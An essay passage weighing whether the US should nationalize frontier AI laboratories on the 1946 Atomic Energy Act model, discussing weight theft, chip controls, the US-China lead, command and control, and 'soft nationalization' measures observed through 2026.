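The atomic monopoly depended on a material that is hard to make and impossible to duplicate. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, which came from reactors and chemical plants that the government had built at Hanford in Washington State. A second bomb needed another six kilograms. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, since a model is software and anyone who has it can copy it. A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is a file of 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Over a connection that carries 10^10 bits a second, copying it takes

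1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 10^10 = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes.

The owner may not even notice. Nuclear plants keep track of their material much as a shop checks its stock:

missing material = opening stock + material received − material shipped − closing stock.

Nuclear inspectors start to ask about theft when an inventory is short by more than the likely measurement error. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so the same check would find nothing missing even if a federal agency owned every frontier model and thieves copied them all. To protect the models, the agency would have to control who can reach the computers and monitor what leaves the network. A regulator could require a private owner to do the same.

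The comparison works better for hardware. AI Frontiers accepts that advanced chips are the closest analogue to nuclear material. The Federation of American Scientists likewise notes that diplomats have often concentrated on access to materials and equipment in the nuclear field, and on high-performance computers in AI. Nobody can send a chip over a network, few companies can make the best ones, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. Someone with 1,000 smuggled chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach the 10^26 threshold in S. 2938 only after

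10^26 ÷ (10^3 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds,

which is nearly eight years.

That protection weakens as training methods improve. Suppose researchers cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year. After three years, the same result would take 1/27 as much computing, and the smuggler could finish in about three and a half months. Bomb designers also learned to use less plutonium, but physics limited how far they could reduce the amount.

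Controls on chips also do little about a model that already exists, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter fits in the memory of about a dozen high-end chips. Once a company has published the weights, nobody can monitor, restrict or recall the copies. Two experts who criticised the nuclear analogy in Foreign Affairs wrote that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. The nuclear policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons quotes them in her own longer critique (Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). But weights that have never left a guarded data centre are still somewhat like a stockpile, because their holders can decide who gets access.

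AI executives disagree about whether companies should publish their strongest models. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg fear a small group of gatekeepers, while Amodei fears that dangerous capabilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. Altman wants to keep the benefits of openness but have an emergency brake for the most advanced models. A law like section 5 of the 1946 Act would settle this in Amodei's favour, because nobody could publish weights that belonged to a federal commission. Defenders of computer networks, as well as attackers, would then lose access to the strongest open models.

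### An industry in private hands

Governments developed nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies pay for most AI research and hope to sell the results. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at less than $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion. Poneman concluded that it was too late for a government monopoly because private companies already led the field. The roundtable's participants thought the government had only limited means of directing AI's development, and recommended that it rely partly on existing corporate law and on tort law, which makes people pay for harm they cause.

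The public's dependence on AI further weakens the comparison. In 1946 almost nobody outside the government used nuclear fission, so the monopoly interrupted no one's business. A monopoly on AI could disrupt hospitals, banks and software firms, which now build AI models into their daily work. The state also has less reason to own AI production if AI turns out to be a general input like electricity, which companies combine with their own tools to make thousands of different products. It could keep military applications secret without owning the whole industry, just as the armed forces keep submarine designs secret without owning the steel industry.

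A reader replying to the essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues fairly convincingly that training a frontier model is a single hard step that a rival could skip by stealing one file, and that electricity, aviation and the internet had no such step. If the model is powerful enough, protecting its weights and the training methods that researchers carry in their heads becomes a matter of national security. On this view, the government would need to control a few laboratories and could leave the rest of the economy alone.

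*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also bases its case on the risk of theft. It describes every American frontier laboratory as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning spies for the Chinese Communist Party are already inside. Outsiders can hardly check that claim. Like Aschenbrenner's warning about spies, it supports better security more directly than it supports a change of owner.

The United States has taken over a private industry that the whole economy used. President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a 1916 law. In March 1918 Congress guaranteed the owners a yearly payment based on their average operating income over the previous three years, and the government returned the railways in 1920. Private ownership therefore does not by itself rule out a takeover by statute, and leasing the companies would avoid the enormous cost of buying them. But the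 1918 formula would pay nothing to an AI company that had lost money in all three years, and its shareholders would sue for more.

The railways are also a poor precedent for a monopoly. Wilson wanted to run trains on existing tracks during a war and did not need to stop anyone from building a new line. AI researchers can also take their knowledge to a new employer, whereas railway workers could not take the tracks.

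### Rivals outside American law

The 1946 Act bound only people under American jurisdiction. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good uranium ore. In July 1949 American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after the first American test, using a design that closely followed one spies had passed on.

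Secrecy also affected Britain, an ally whose scientists had worked on the American bomb. The Act ended most of the exchange of information between the two countries. In January 1947 British ministers secretly decided to build their own bomb, which Britain tested in 1952. They would probably have wanted one anyway, but the Act made continued partnership a much less attractive alternative.

The American lead in AI is much shorter than its nuclear lead was. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, had estimated by 2024 that Chinese models were 18 months behind. The best Chinese models that anyone can download are now only months behind the best American ones. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank that opposes arms control for AI, agrees that China is behind in several critical areas, above all in foundation models, the large general models on which companies build their products.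 Passing a takeover law and setting up an agency to carry it out could easily take Congress longer than the present lead.

It would also be hard to know whether the AI monopoly still existed. An American weather plane picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test within days, so Washington soon knew it had lost its nuclear monopoly. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that a rival's progress in AI is harder to observe. Anyone can test a Chinese model after its release, but a laboratory may keep a stronger one for its own use.

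Whether a monopoly would preserve the lead depends on how much it slowed each side. Suppose the lead is six months, and the monopoly cut American progress to 75 per cent of its present pace and Chinese progress to 90 per cent. China would gain 0.15 months every month, and the lead would be gone after

6 ÷ 0.15 = 40 months.

If the monopoly cut Chinese progress to 60 per cent instead, the lead would grow. Whether the lead grows therefore depends largely on how much Chinese developers rely on American work. They can read published research, train their models on the outputs of American models, and use stolen weights or methods. A closed American project would make all of this harder.

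China has strengths that an American monopoly would not affect. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons of the bomb project are talent and steady research funding, and that China is applying them. The bomb grew out of decades of open science, so a state that closed its research too early could lose access to ideas it depended on.

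A monopoly could also drive customers to Chinese developers. The Cairo Review warns that each time Washington gains more power over American releases, open models, particularly Chinese ones, become more attractive because users think Washington is less able to interfere with them. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November 2026 that American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash were already using Chinese models. A faithful copy of the 1946 Act would ban private ownership of any model above the threshold, including foreign ones. Police would then have to search company servers and home computers for illegal files, while businesses in other countries kept using the same models freely.

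The Chinese government's behaviour is some evidence against nationalizing AI laboratories. It has far more power over private companies than Washington does and could seize its laboratories fairly easily, but it has apparently decided that it would get less out of them if it did. An essay in The Cairo Review describes its approach as "state steering", in which officials use registration rules, state contracts and access to computing to direct companies that remain largely private. The essay argues that the best laboratories need talented engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment, and that a nationalized one could fall behind even with plenty of state computers.

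An American attempt at a monopoly might also provoke China. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against Manhattan Project style super intelligent AI race* (March 2025) reported on a policy paper by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two AI company heads. They argued that countries should be as wary of racing for a monopoly on superintelligence as of seeking one on nuclear weapons, because rivals might sabotage or attack the project before it succeeded. A single government site would be an obvious target, although rivals could also attack several private ones.

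A monopoly would probably slow Chinese developers for a while. But the government could get much of the same effect without giving up competition between American laboratories, by limiting who may use the strongest American models and helping companies guard the models' weights.

Supporters of a takeover can still reply that their law has a domestic purpose. The 1946 Act remained useful after the Soviet Union built a bomb because it kept bomb material out of private hands in the United States, which Congress had also wanted. If the most dangerous models appear first in American laboratories, strict control there could prevent the earliest accidents and thefts, whatever China does later. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), by two nuclear policy experts, doubts that all the lessons of nuclear governance apply to AI, but argues that in both fields governing the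 technology at home is harder and more urgent than building an international framework. This supports domestic rules in general, including a licensing law as much as a government monopoly.

### One finger on the button

Gibbons argues that writers on AI and nuclear weapons have neglected command and control, safety, and what it means to call AI a new Manhattan Project. She finds the nuclear comparison useful for thinking about command and control. In the United States, the president alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons, and the heads of AI companies likewise make decisions, almost alone, that could eventually harm millions of people. The harm from AI would come through users who misused a released model, perhaps to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid, but she thinks the warning about giving one person so much responsibility still applies.

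This warning counts against a takeover as well as the present system, because the president can now dismiss the commissioners of almost any agency that Congress might put in charge of releases. Gibbons notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and that in some other nuclear-armed countries more than one person makes the decision. The equivalent for AI would be to require a company and a regulator to approve a dangerous release independently. Their independence is easier to arrange when the company is private, because a state-owned laboratory and its regulator might both answer to the president.

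Nobody yet knows how to make AI meet the kind of safety standard set for nuclear weapons. Since 1968 the US military has required that a warhead in an accident, such as a fire or a plane crash, have no more than a one in a million chance of a nuclear explosion. Engineers can work towards that figure because a warhead has a fixed design and they can test its parts separately. An AI model's behaviour depends on what millions of users ask it to do, and no developer can calculate a comparable figure. Participants in the Washington roundtable also considered the risks of nuclear weapons comparatively well understood and those of AI uncertain and changing.

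State ownership would not supply the missing knowledge, and it did not prevent nuclear accidents. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to arm it. The nuclear safety practice that applies to AI is setting a strict requirement before anyone deploys the technology, and Congress could impose such a requirement on private companies.

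Politicians use the Manhattan Project more than any other part of the nuclear comparison. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, a few months after the Review Commission recommended such a programme. Gibbons believes that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, and wants the government to have space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, both of which are harder to find in a race. Some participants at the roundtable also criticised Washington's habit of invoking the project, because so much frontier AI work happens outside government.

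An opinion article in Common Dreams accepts the comparison with the bomb almost entirely and concludes that nobody should repeat the project. Scientists had joined it to beat Nazi Germany, but by late 1944, before they finished, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned this, but nearly everyone else carried on. This is a good reason to doubt that a national AI project would stop if its original justification disappeared. It is less relevant to a law that restricts private training, since such a law could also be used to slow the race.

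### Control without a takeover statute

Another objection is that the federal government can achieve its aims without owning anything. The soft nationalization thesis, set out in 2024, predicted that officials would gradually increase their control over AI companies as national security worries grew, and would take them over fully only as a last resort. Its proponents thought a takeover would damage the American lead and would be difficult in such a large industry, which already had more than $1 trillion in private funding. They listed thirteen groups of measures that officials might combine, ranging from reporting rules and government staff inside laboratories to lists of approved customers and seats on company boards.

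The Cairo Review describes a similar process in stages. In its account, a "hard" nationalization would come only if the earlier stages failed or a crisis occurred. It lists four events that could push Washington toward it: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, or a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

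| Stage | What it would involve | What the government had done by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Compulsory reports, tests and disclosure of large computing clusters | Arranged voluntary tests and early access to models |
| Conditional permission | Official control over some releases, with vetted users | Restricted two Anthropic models for less than three weeks; asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first |
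| Operational integration | Classified development, secure sites and government control over computing capacity | Bought models for military and intelligence use; issued no order directing a laboratory's capacity |
| Hard nationalization | State takeover of a laboratory | Nothing |

The 2024 thesis predicted the main point well. In 2026 the government intervened repeatedly, using existing powers and informal pressure, without taking over a company. The Commerce Department let about 100 vetted organisations use Mythos 5, an arrangement very like the list of approved customers the thesis had described. But the thesis listed thirteen groups of measures, which cover almost anything a government might do to a company, so some of them were bound to be used. Its prediction that officials would stop short of ownership was riskier, and it has held so far.

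The Cairo Review deserves less credit as a forecast because it was written with knowledge of the June order and the restriction on Fable 5. It correctly predicted that control would grow more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. Its stages fit events less well. Officials restricted particular models before any federal law required companies to report on them, so part of the second stage came before the first was complete.

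Government control has not grown steadily, either. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models share their safety-test results. The Cairo Review treats this as the step that made official access normal, but President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The export controls on Anthropic also ended within weeks. The Pentagon's dispute with the company fits the sequence even less well. The government needed Claude for military work, yet it punished Anthropic by declaring it a supply-chain risk. This made the third stage's operational integration less likely for that company.

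The companies themselves have asked for more formal regulation. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a detailed case for regulating frontier AI within a five-week period, and that Washington had twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models in the same period. The companies may prefer a written rule because they expect to help write it, but their request shows that even the best-connected companies found informal control unsatisfactory.

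The events of 2026 suggest that the government does not need a takeover statute to gain access to models or influence their release, since it obtained a good deal of both from companies it did not own. Its informal powers over training are much weaker. Export rules govern transfers to foreigners, the voluntary framework applies shortly before a release, and procurement decisions affect only what the government buys. Officials would probably still need a new law from Congress to stop an American company from training a dangerous model on its own computers, but that law could require a licence without taking the company from its owners.
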